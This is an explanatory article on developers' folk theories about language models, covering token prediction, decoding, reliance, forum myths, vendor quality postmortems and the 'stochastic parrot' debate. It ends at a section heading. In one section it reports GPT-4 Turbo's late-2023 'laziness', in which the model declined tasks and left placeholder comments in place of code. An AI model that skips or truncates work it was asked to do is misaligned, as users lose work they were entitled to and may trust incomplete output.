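# What developers believe about how language models think, and how those beliefs affect their reliance on them

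## Background: language models, folk theories and reliance

A large language model is a program that produces text, including code, by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Software developers use these models to write, explain and review code, and some build products on them. In annual surveys by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, the share of developers who said they use AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to the site's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

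A language model's source code explains very little of its behaviour, which comes from billions of numbers set during training. Nobody can read those numbers the way a developer reads a function, so developers use informal explanations, such as that the model "only predicts words" or that "a hidden stack of priorities overrides my instructions". Researchers call these explanations folk theories. They matter because people act on them. A developer who thinks of a model as autocomplete may check every line it produces, while one who thinks of it as an expert colleague may check none. Whether beliefs about the mechanism change behaviour in this way is an empirical question that is not fully settled.

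### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, but a long variable name may take several. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. For example, after "The build", a toy model with only three possible continuations might give "failed" a probability of 0.5, "passed" 0.3 and "is" 0.2. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more.

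These probabilities come from pretraining, in which a company runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its weights (the numbers inside it) to make one quantity small, the next-token loss:

L = −Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

The loss is a sum over the tokens of the training text. For example, if each word in "The build failed" is one token, the model might give "The" a probability of 0.2 at the start, "build" 0.05 after "The", and "failed" 0.5 after "The build". With natural logarithms, the three terms are 1.61, 3.00 and 0.69, and the loss is 5.30. If an adjustment to the weights raises the probability of "failed" to 0.8, its term drops to 0.22 and the total to 4.83. If the model had given "failed" a probability of only 0.01, its term would have been 4.61, so training heavily penalizes assigning a very low probability to the token that actually comes next.

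The loss on real text never reaches zero, because the same opening can continue in different ways. If half of the training passages that begin "The build" continue with "failed", the lowest average loss comes from giving "failed" a probability of 0.5. Training therefore produces a probability distribution over continuations. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Lin (2026) contrasts this with the table of canned completions that people sometimes imagine. There is a separate dispute over how much the training objective implies about what a model can do.

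A rule called a decoding policy determines how the next token is chosen from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here "failed". Temperature sampling adjusts the distribution and then draws from it at random. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens the toy probabilities to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, while a temperature of 2 flattens them to about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. Top-p sampling excludes the least likely tokens, so a threshold of 0.8 leaves only "failed" and "passed" in the draw. The program then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again. If the draw involves any randomness, the same prompt can produce working code on one run and broken code on another, even though the model hasn't changed.

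A model that has only been pretrained continues documents. Companies turn it into an assistant through post-training. In instruction tuning, they train it on curated pairs of instructions and responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect people's preferences between outputs and use them as a reward signal. Both procedures update the weights set in pretraining, so the result is a different model, with different probabilities throughout.

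The deployed system that a developer opens in an editor combines the model with a system prompt (instructions that the vendor or the developer places before the user's message), tools, stores of saved information, filters and an interface. Software around the model can treat some of its output as commands, for instance to read a file or run the tests, and can feed the results back into the next prompt. The model still predicts tokens at each step, while the system as a whole edits files and runs programs.

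### Folk theories and mental models

Research on folk theories of machines draws a good deal on work about the household thermostat. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed Michigan residents and found two explanations of how thermostats work. According to the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off. According to the valve theory, the dial works like a gas pedal, so more heat comes out when it is turned further. Heating engineers reject the valve theory because the furnace runs at one constant rate. Yet of the 12 people in Kempton's more detailed interviews, two held it in full and at least three in part. Kempton guessed from these interviews and two other small studies that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of it.

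The study is still worth reading forty years on because it shows how well a wrong theory can work. People who hold the valve theory turn the heat up in cold weather, which is right for many draughty houses, and they readily believe, correctly, that turning it down at night saves fuel. One informant's husband, who understood the thermostat but had no theory of how houses lose heat, reasoned that turning it down at night saves nothing because the furnace has to warm the whole house again in the morning. The valve theory does lead people to adjust the dial needlessly, and it is hard to correct. An informant named Bill worked out a partial feedback theory under Kempton's questioning, but said seven months later that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, a later British study, also found distinct, inaccurate mental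 models of how home heating works.

Kempton called these beliefs "folk" because a social group shares them and people acquire them from everyday experience or from one another, and "theories" because they cover many similar cases, allow predictions and guide behaviour. Kempton contrasted them with the "institutionalized" theories that specialists learn from scientific literature and experiments. Lin instead uses "folk" to describe the kind of explanation, regardless of the speaker's expertise, so a researcher can hold an informal account and a technical one at the same time.

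Lin's sense of "folk theory" is the useful one for developers, because an engineer who can derive the loss function above may still say, when a test fails, that the model is being lazy today. Some folk theories begin as careful technical claims. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad critique of the scale of language models, the origin of their data and the harms of synthetic text, and "a blurry JPEG of the Web" was an analogy with lossy compression. Lin argues that such phrases become folk theories when people take them out of their original context and reuse them as general accounts of what language models are.

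A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system, which they use to predict what it will do. The term comes from cognitive psychology, and by the 1980s researchers were using it to study how people learn to operate devices and, soon after, text editors. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* complain that the literature often uses "mental model" and "folk theory" interchangeably, but the two differ. For Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, a mental model has to let a person predict what the system will do if they change an input. It need not describe how the system works internally, just as people can set a refrigerator's controls without knowing the thermodynamics of refrigeration. Folk theories are looser and can include beliefs about the motives of the people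 who built the system. For example, a developer's suspicion that a vendor has quietly made a model worse to save money is a folk theory but hardly a mental model.

Mental models also differ in depth. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) adopts a distinction from earlier work on music recommenders between functional mental models, which cover how to use a system, and structural ones, which also cover how it works inside. A developer with a functional model knows that pasting in the full error message gets a better fix. One with a structural model also knows that this is because the language model can use only what is in its weights or in the text it is given. Structural knowledge is helpful in some settings. The paper cites research on adaptive cruise control in which drivers who understood its operating logic were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers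 who knew only the interface.

Some beliefs about AI don't fit this division. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies that drew out people's mental models of AI systems, and found analogies and human-like descriptions alongside functional and structural accounts. An analogy such as "It's like a keen intern" explains neither how to operate the system nor how it works inside. The design researcher Donald Norman, cited in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023), noted that people's mental models are often incomplete and unstable, blur the boundaries between parts of a system and favour simple rules. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues give an example relevant to developers, in which a user believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore (a list of files to leave out of version control) and may therefore unintentionally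 send sensitive data to an outside company.

The idea of folk theories found new use in the study of social media, because platforms rank posts by rules that they do not fully explain. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) summarises research in which Facebook users formed theories of their feed and made concrete plans based on them. When the researchers made more of the feed's workings visible, users came up with several theories and compared them more readily. Participants in the study *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) believed that feed algorithms treat all content as emotionally equal, and they formed other theories to make sense of feed behaviour that left them distrustful and frustrated.

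Most of this research recorded people's beliefs without checking whether they were right. To check, Popowski and colleagues showed 1,250 participants a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without describing the algorithm, and then asked which of two new posts it would rank higher. Participants predicted best when the algorithm followed a single concept that they already knew and applied it as they would have done. If any of these conditions failed, accuracy fell close to chance. Some of the predictable algorithms used large language models, while some of the unpredictable ones only counted words. So people can predict a system without understanding its mechanism if it behaves like something they already understand. The study tested only the ranking of posts, so applying its result to coding tools relies on analogy.

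### Lin's four distinctions and six misconceptions

Judging a folk theory about language models requires a more careful account to compare it with. Lin offers a compact one based on four distinctions.

A company may have trained a model to predict tokens, but its users interact with a system that also includes tools, retrieved documents and instructions. On FreshQA, a test of factual accuracy, GPT-4 scored 32.6% to 49.0% higher with retrieved material in its prompt than without it. A statement about "what GPT-4 knows" would leave out this difference.

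Lin also distinguishes the learned distribution from a single sample. A developer who tries a prompt once has seen only one sample, generated under one decoding policy. Lin thinks product choices, such as a low temperature and post-training that favours generic phrasing, mostly explain the bland, cautious tone that many people consider inherent to language models.

In Lin's scheme, memory sits in three places. The weights hold a lossy compression of the training data and stay fixed while people use the model. The context holds the current conversation and any files or search results the software has added, up to a limit. Outside storage holds logs, user profiles and documents, and the product copies selected parts of these into the context. A coding assistant may get information about a popular library from its weights, the code in the open file from its context, and a team's naming conventions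 from a notes file that the tool loads at the start of every session. Each source can be outdated or missing independently of the others.

The fourth distinction is between competence, which is performing a task well, and agency, which is having beliefs, desires or intentions. It is the least secure of the four. Lin states flatly that current models lack human-like understanding, unified beliefs and consciousness, but concedes in the conclusion that the framework does not settle whether they genuinely understand or have agency. In a modest form, the distinction is still useful as a reminder to developers to ask which tasks a system performs reliably, and to infer nothing about its inner life from a fluent sentence that begins "I decided".

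With these distinctions Lin diagnoses six misconceptions, each of which has some truth in it:

1. Language models are just autocomplete or "stochastic parrots", a description that fits the pretraining objective and leaves out post-training and everything built around the model.
2. They are the average of the internet, although pretraining fits a whole distribution, including its rare patterns, and settings determine which part of it users get.
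3. They merely memorise their training data, when in fact they reproduce some passages word for word but mostly recombine patterns from many sources.
4. They remember everything about a user, or else nothing, whereas the answer depends on what a particular product stores and reuses.
5. Post-training is a removable safety filter on a neutral core, although it changes the same weights that encode knowledge and skill.
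6. They think like humans, or else understand nothing at all, two opposite views that both run task performance together with having a human-like mind.

The filter theory is partly right, as Lin's own case study of DeepSeek-R1 shows. DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In the official app, filters that are separate from the model run on the company's servers and interrupt or overwrite answers on politically sensitive topics. The rest of the censorship is in the weights, and outside groups have reduced it by training the model further or editing the weights. A developer may therefore be right to blame "the filter" for a refusal in the app, but the downloaded model can refuse without it.

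Lin's paper is conceptual and has no new data. Its worked examples come from academic publishers' AI policies, and it does not estimate how many developers hold any of the six views or how much harm the views do them. It is useful for sorting claims, because Lin counts a claim as a misconception only if it blurs one of the distinctions and invites a mistaken inference. "It predicts the next token" is therefore sound unless someone concludes from it that the system cannot, for example, run a test suite.

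### Reliance and trust

Reliance means acting on a model's output. A developer who asks for a script to convert a database, tests it on a copy and then runs it on the real database has sensibly relied on the model. Over-reliance means accepting an output that one should have checked or rejected. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who defers to the system and accepts suggested code that contains security vulnerabilities, even when they have the expertise to act differently. Under-reliance means rejecting, redoing or needlessly checking an output that one should have used. For example, a developer might delete a correct fix for a date-handling bug because the model's last suggestion was wrong, then spend the afternoon writing the same ten lines.

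Definitions of over-reliance differ on whether the advice has to be wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By that definition, a developer who merges a payment module without reading it has not over-relied if the code happens to be correct. When Ibrahim and colleagues classified reported AI incidents, they counted reliance without adequate verification or supervision, which treats the missing check as the fault. This wider definition suits software better because a team has to decide how much to check before it knows whether the code is correct. But it is harder to measure, because someone has to judge how much checking would have been adequate.

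Neither definition mentions trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of AI advisors, describes trust as an attitude, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. Reliance, by contrast, is observable. The two don't always match. People who distrust a tool may still use it because it saves time or because they have no choice, and people who trust it may still check its work out of habit. Research on automation therefore aims for reliance that matches the system's actual reliability, rather than maximum trust. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) applies this goal to the decision to accept generated code.

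Surveys of developers show a gap between trust in AI tools and reliance on them. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reported that in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 47.1% of respondents used AI tools daily and another 17.7% weekly, while 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it. Many regular users evidently did not trust the tools. Among the practitioners surveyed for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 44.5% mostly or completely trusted unmodified AI-generated code, yet 89.8% said they always or often verified it. The verification figure is self-reported, and one developer interviewed for the same study admitted to occasionally pushing AI-generated code without adequate review.

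Researchers can measure reliance directly in experiments, but few experiments have included experts. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies, most published between 2023 and 2025, that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics. Twenty of them studied novices, and only two studied people with experience of the domain or of AI.

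## How developers form theories on forums and from their own tests

A developer's theory about a language model can begin when the model does something that makes no sense, such as leaving half a function as a comment or undoing a change from ten minutes earlier. The developer looks for a cause, finds a forum post about something similar, borrows its explanation and tries a different prompt. If the next output is better, the explanation seems right, and the developer may post it too. Other people then repeat it, often without mentioning the prompt or model version. Bad explanations spread this way as well as good ones because few of the people who repeat them can check them.

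### From a strange output to a shared explanation

People interpret the same strange output differently depending on their background. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) interviewed 20 people after they had used ChatGPT 3.5 and encountered nonsensical answers. Participants who had a computer science background or already used language models regularly saw the nonsense as an error, while novices saw it as the model acting on its own. The study is small and the model is old. The study also groups trained people with frequent users, so its results don't show whether education or exposure explains the difference. Still, a developer would normally start debugging by treating a bad answer as an error. This implies that there is a cause to find, but not whether it lies in the weights, the prompt, the random draw or the software around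 the model.

The closest look at how developers search for that cause together is *It would work for me too*, for which Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 people in July and August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. All of them programmed regularly for work or study and used tools such as GitHub Copilot, Tabnine and Kite, which mainly completed code as the programmer typed. They described threads in which people posted bizarre suggestions from the tools along with the surrounding code, guessed at causes and sometimes proposed experiments to test the guesses. One participant had tried to reconstruct the prompt behind a wrong Copilot suggestion. Another liked to read other people's experiments with GPT-3 prompts, because comparing prompt and output showed which words had made the difference.

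This is a decent method when the evidence is complete, but the evidence was often incomplete. Participants complained that posts left out editor settings and project dependencies, and that they could not copy a prompt out of a video. Some dismissed any use they could not reproduce as "misinformation". That was too hasty, since a different setting or a different random sample could explain the failure.

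Participants said that what they read affected how they used these tools. One tried Tabnine after seeing a post that credited it with 20% to 30% of the code in a file, but gave it up after finding that it mostly finished lines. Another started spending more time on verification after reading about a security breach that involved Copilot's code. But Cheng and colleagues recruited people who already followed online discussions of these tools, so the interviews don't show how many developers learn this way. In the second part of the study, 11 developers reacted to mock-ups that built community ratings and shared experiences into Copilot. The researchers used these sessions to explore designs and did not measure whether the participants' theories were correct.

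People without technical training build theories in much the same way. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, ran focus groups with laypeople and found that they interpreted terms such as "machine learning", drew conclusions from using chatbots and made analogies with familiar objects. The resulting theories shaped how they used the chatbots. Developers have some advantages, since they can rerun an example, change one line and read the code around it. But their vocabulary may mislead them, because someone who knows exactly what "memory" or "priority" means in ordinary software can easily assume that the word means the same thing in a language model. Developers can also ask the model why it did something, but its answer may not be reliable, however fluent it is.

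### What later studies of forums counted

Later studies of developer forums are much larger, but they sort posts by subject rather than by the poster's explanation. *Developer Challenges on Large Language Models* (Alam, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) analysed 8,593 posts from Stack Overflow and 26,474 questions from OpenAI's developer forum, on topics including API errors, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. People on Stack Overflow mostly asked how to do something, while those on OpenAI's forum mostly wanted help troubleshooting. About 79% of the Stack Overflow posts had no resolution, and more than half of the questions on OpenAI's forum had fewer than three replies, so many developers may have had to guess.

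In *How Developers Discuss Generative AI*, Rumriankit, Monden and colleagues (2026) examined issues from January 2021 to June 2026 in the tracker of the code editor Visual Studio Code. A keyword search found 43,806 issues, and a classifier kept 25,227 of them as being about AI. In a hand-checked sample of 169 of these, 49.1% concerned bugs, 20.7% productivity and workflow, and only 2.4% hallucination. The researchers conclude that developers mostly discuss how to operate the tools and seldom the underlying technology. That is true of this tracker, but people use it to report faults to the editor's maintainers, so it is a poor place to look for speculation about how models work inside. A topic model would also miss many theories. For example, a report that the assistant "deliberately ignores" a file implies that the assistant has intentions, but the topic model would probably group it with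 other complaints about file handling.

Even in more casual forums, people seem to spend little time discussing how language models work. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), a study of creative communities on Reddit, found that a topic labelled "How Language Models Work" made up 1.1% of the discussion. Another topic, covering capabilities, limits and misconceptions, made up 7.7%. Members of these communities are mainly interested in making things with AI, and the study did not single out developers.

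Interviewers have mostly not asked this question either. For *LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development* (2025), Tabarsi, Reichert and colleagues interviewed 16 professional developers, all early adopters, between March and July 2023. The prepared questions covered how the developers used ChatGPT, how they tested its code and how much they trusted it, but not how they thought it arrived at its answers. Two other studies come closer. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) found that some scientists who write code have wrong ideas about where answers come from, such as that ChatGPT looks up a library's documentation like a web search. The researchers saw a need to study whether such ideas affect how carefully people check code. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examines what programming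 users get wrong about their tools.

There is therefore very little direct evidence about what developers believe happens inside a language model. None of these studies shows what share of developers hold a particular theory or where they got it. There is better evidence about a few forum theories that became popular enough for someone to test.

### GPT-4's winter break

In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, giving short answers, declining tasks, or writing code with comments such as "add logic here" in place of the logic. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints in December, said it had not updated the model since November 11, and promised to look into the problem, according to Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)*.

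OpenAI gave no cause, so users suggested that GPT-4 might be imitating people, who slow down in December and put off big projects until the new year. GPT-4 had learned from text that people wrote, and it could have adopted this pattern if its system prompt contained the date. Science Times (2023) reported one user's version of this idea. The theory is respectable, though it sounds like a joke, because it requires only next-token prediction and a date in the context, and anyone with access to OpenAI's programming interface (API) could test it.

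The developer Rob Lynch tested whether the date in a system prompt affects the length of GPT-4 Turbo's responses. He gave the model the same coding task under two system prompts, one with a date in May and one with a date in December, and collected 477 completions for each. The average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, about 5% shorter. In his post, which the developer Simon Willison quoted, Lynch reported a t-test with a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. If the date made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in four million experiments.

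Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, disagreed. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, Arawjo objected that the lengths of ChatGPT's responses do not follow a normal distribution, which a t-test assumes, and found no significant difference with a more suitable test. This objection alone is not decisive, because a t-test usually works well on skewed data with 477 completions on each side. Arawjo's failure to reproduce the effect is a stronger reason to doubt it. Science Times quotes an update in which Arawjo still could not find the effect with a sample of 240.

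Arawjo's failure to repeat Lynch's result is strong evidence against a general December effect of the size that Lynch measured. Lynch's figures imply that the length of individual completions had a standard deviation of about 630. If Arawjo collected 240 completions for each date, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 630 × √(2/240), or about 58. A true gap of 212 would then be 3.7 standard errors, and a test at the usual 5% level would detect it about 96% of the time.

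Lynch's result is too extreme to put down to luck. The effect may have depended on the exact wording of the prompt, or something other than the date may have differed between the two batches. For example, if all the May completions ran first and the service changed slightly before the December ones, the change would look like a seasonal effect. Alternating the two prompts would rule this out.

By then, Semafor had reported the 5% figure, with the caveat that nobody had proved the theory. Even if the figure were right, it could hardly explain users' complaints about missing code, since an answer that is 5% shorter may still contain the whole program.

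The laziness was real, and another developer found a better way to measure it. Aider's developers assembled 89 Python refactoring tasks for their open-source coding tool, of a kind that tended to make GPT-4 Turbo leave code out. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* reports that the model scored 20% with the tool's existing edit format and wrote lazy comments on 12 of the tasks. When the tool requested edits as unified diffs, a standard format that lists changed lines, laziness fell by a factor of three. Because the tasks were chosen to provoke the problem, 12 out of 89 does not estimate how often it happened in ordinary work. But the comparison shows that the output format the tool required was part of the cause.

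In January 2024 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo that was meant to be less lazy, but Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* found it lazier on the same benchmark. Such results can influence what people buy. One person on the user forum of Cursor, a code editor, cited the benchmark and similar complaints on Discord, X and Reddit, and had given up the idea of buying Cursor for a whole team because it required the new models. The benchmark was solid evidence about one kind of task, but the social media complaints added much less, since many of the people posting may have been repeating one another.

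### Tips, threats and ten-run tests

Many developers have a favourite phrase that is supposed to get better answers from a model. Semafor's report on the winter break mentioned as established fact that ChatGPT does better when told to "take a breath" or told that you have no hands. Other developers offer the model a tip or threaten it. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in May 2025 that models tend to do better when people threaten them.

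The first of these phrases came from research. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), Yang, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind had language models search for prompts that raised scores on grade-school maths problems. Google's PaLM 2 got 80.2% right with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", compared with 71.8% with the better-known "Let's think step by step". People on forums passed on the phrase without saying that the result applied to one model and one type of problem.

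Tips and threats have done worse in controlled tests. In *Prompting Science Report 3* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School added various offers and threats to difficult multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks and ran each question repeatedly. In general, neither had a significant effect on accuracy. On individual questions, though, a change of wording could help or hurt considerably, and the researchers saw no way to predict which. A developer who believes in tipping may therefore have seen a real improvement on one problem and wrongly expected it on others. The experiment covered exam questions, so it does not rule out other effects, on the length of generated code, for example.

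The other likely explanation is chance. Suppose two prompts each produce working code 70% of the time, and a developer runs each of them ten times. The probability of exactly k successes is

P(k) = C(10, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the ten runs succeed. Multiplying these probabilities for every pair of counts, one from each prompt, gives the chance of each possible gap. The two counts are equal in 19.3% of comparisons and differ by one in 34.4%. In the remaining 46.3%, they differ by two or more. So almost half the time, the developer will see something like eight successes against six and be tempted to prefer one of two equally good prompts. A gap of three or more turns up in 22% of comparisons.

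Small tests are also bad at finding differences that exist. If one prompt really works 70% of the time and the other 80%, then in ten runs each the worse prompt comes out ahead 22% of the time and ties another 18%. The standard approximation for the number of runs that each prompt needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For rates of 70% and 80%, this is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 runs of each prompt. The number depends heavily on the size of the difference:

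| True success rates | Runs needed for each prompt |
|---|---|
| 70% and 75% | about 1,250 |
| 70% and 80% | about 290 |
| 70% and 90% | about 60 |

A team whose test suite can judge the code automatically might do 580 runs overnight, but a developer who has to read every answer will do fewer and rely on impressions. Even 290 runs of a single task give evidence only about that task, so someone who wants a rule for everyday use would need to spread the runs over many different tasks.

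Forums make the problem worse because people post selectively. If 100 developers each test a useless phrase with ten runs before adding it and ten after, and the success rate stays at 70%, about 11 of them will see at least three more successes with the phrase, and about 11 will see at least three fewer. If the first group posts its results and the others don't, a reader finds 11 independent, honest reports that the phrase works. More reports of this kind would not help, because the results from developers who saw no improvement would still be missing.

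### Secretly degraded models

Comparing last month's answers with today's has another weakness: the system may have changed in between. Many users believe that vendors deliberately make their models worse, usually to save money. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) studied 668,063 posts from 20 AI-related Reddit communities between October 2022 and December 2025. Among posts that mentioned a single system, 38% were negative and 20% positive. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the negative share rose by 10.3 percentage points, and more posts complained of declining performance or a downgrade. Some of the anger was about OpenAI removing GPT-4o, an older model that many users were attached to. The study covered Reddit users in general, not developers specifically, and did not try to establish whether the models had become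 worse.

Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were getting significantly worse in some cases. James Zou, one of the researchers, warned in CIO Dive that a sudden change in a model's behaviour or formatting could break software that depends on it.

Anthropic has twice investigated complaints about its Claude models and confirmed that something was wrong. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, the company traced complaints from August and early September to three infrastructure bugs. One of them sent some requests to servers set up for a different context length. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, and about 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message during the period. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to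 have later ones go there too, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed none. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Of the Claude releases that Rahimzadeh and colleagues examined, only Claude 4.1, which came out that August, coincided with a rise in negative posts on Reddit, of 6.4 points.

The second investigation, in spring 2026, is more instructive for developers because the faults lay in the coding tool. As Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains, three separate changes were responsible:

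- On March 4 the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits could make the interface appear frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 it tried to save processing by clearing old reasoning, once, from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, until a fix on April 10.
- On April 16 it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction on April 20.

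Users who called Claude forgetful in those weeks were closer to the truth than they may have realised, because in the affected sessions the software was discarding the model's record of why it had made earlier edits. Users who concluded that Anthropic had swapped in a weaker model were wrong. Willison (2026) observed that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems", but that these were in the software around the models, not the models themselves. The API was unaffected, so a developer who used Claude through the API and one who used Claude Code could have disagreed about whether it had declined, even though both described their own experience correctly.

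This episode only partly supports the theory of deliberate degradation. Anthropic deliberately traded some quality for speed when it lowered the default effort, which also made users' allowances last longer. But it announced the change in a dialog inside the product and let users switch back, though most stayed on medium. The other two losses of quality were mistakes. This is all Anthropic's own account, which outsiders cannot fully check, but a vendor that wanted to hide a cut in quality would have had little reason to publish the dates.

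The company began looking into reports in early March, but at first could not distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback, and neither staff use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. It credits users who sent in feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples with making the fixes possible. Cheng and colleagues' participants found that many posts lacked such details.

Complaints can also grow when a model has not changed. Fortune (2024) reported that Reddit users were arguing about whether older versions of ChatGPT had been better or the novelty had worn off. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested the second possibility using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and can choose either one, call it a tie or say that both are bad. Many of the models were fixed versions,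 so the researchers had 1,260,967 blind votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that stayed the same.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that appeared often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. Harder questions explain little of the rise, which was still 1.57 points a month after the researchers adjusted for the language, difficulty and length of the prompts. An influx of harsher voters alone doesn't explain it either, because the rise was 1.90 points a month among returning voters, whom the researchers tracked through network addresses. The stronger model in each pair kept winning about the same share of the decisive votes throughout 2024, so voters still agreed on which answer was better even as they became much less willing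 to call either one acceptable.

The data do not include the text of the prompts, so Chen and colleagues cannot fully rule out that people's questions changed. They also cannot distinguish higher standards from closer reading among the voters, who were members of the public interested in AI and not necessarily developers. But the effect is large, and 17 of the 18 unchanged models with the most votes showed a significant rise in rejections. Anyone who tracked each model separately would have concluded that almost all of them were getting worse.

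A developer who suspects a decline therefore needs a fixed point of comparison, and Chen and colleagues recommend judging an unchanged reference model alongside the current product. A developer could do this on a small scale by keeping a few dozen past tasks with automated tests and running them on both a dated snapshot of the model and the current tool. If only the tool gets worse, the surrounding software is the likely cause. If neither gets worse, the developer's standards or tasks may have changed, although a short test run could still miss a fault like Claude Code's memory bug, which appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour.

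## The theory that a model only predicts words

The theory that a language model only predicts words is much more general than theories about winter breaks or secret downgrades, which each explain one kind of fault. People use it both to explain what models get wrong and to dismiss what they get right. In its strongest version, the theory holds that a model takes in text and returns probabilities for the next token, and that training adjusted its weights until those probabilities fitted text people had written. On this view, the model never had access to the things the text is about, or a reason to look further than the next token, so anything in its output that looks like planning, reasoning or invention must be an imitation of people who planned, reasoned and invented.

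Most of the theory's premises are true, but the inference from them to its conclusion is weak. Some of the writers who coined the theory's slogans were more careful about that inference than the people who repeat them.

### Where the slogans came from

The term "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), who asked whether ever larger language models were worth the expense and harm. They cited energy use, costs that shut out poorer research groups, stereotypes in the training text, and datasets too large to document. They also worried that nobody is accountable for whether generated text is true. In one of their examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" on Facebook into "attack them".

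The parrot appears in a passage about why generated text seems meaningful. Readers automatically imagine a writer with something to say, even when there isn't one. Bender and colleagues argued that the text comes only from a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. Their first reason was that training text contains words but not the things the words refer to. Their second was that when researchers removed accidental clues from comprehension tests, they found that models such as BERT, an early language model from Google, had been relying on those clues. The tests are evidence about the models of that time, whereas the first reason would apply to any model trained only on text. So people who use the slogan to deny that models understand anything are repeating a claim the paper makes, but they leave out most of the rest of the paper.

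In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) compared ChatGPT to lossy compression. He argued that a model can't hold the whole Web word for word, so it reconstructs the gist and fills the gaps with something plausible. His example of lossy compression was a Xerox photocopier in Germany that saved space by storing a single copy of any patches that looked alike. When a construction company copied a floor plan, rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres were all labelled 14.13. The error was hard to notice because the numbers were sharp.

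Chiang's essay is more cautious than its title. He conceded that the best way to compress a file of a million sums would probably be to work out the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator. As evidence that language models had not done this, he cited GPT-3, which was almost always right on two-digit sums but only 10% of the time on five-digit ones. He also said the analogy would stop applying once models produced text as good as the text that went into them. A week later, a computer science blog replied with *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023). In its analogy, training removes the randomness from human writing, as a juice maker removes water, and sampling puts some randomness back. The result is text people might have written, rather than a degraded copy of text they did write.

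The word "autocomplete" came naturally to developers because their first language-model tools mainly finished the line they were typing. In a well-known reply to the phrase "glorified autocomplete", Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that being really good at predicting the next word requires understanding what is being said, so training a model to predict well forces it to understand. *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, disputed this. The blogger admitted to spending much of a typical research meeting doing glorified autocomplete in the style of a chatbot. If people can contribute to a meeting that way, a fluent and useful reply is weak evidence of understanding.

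### What a training objective leaves open

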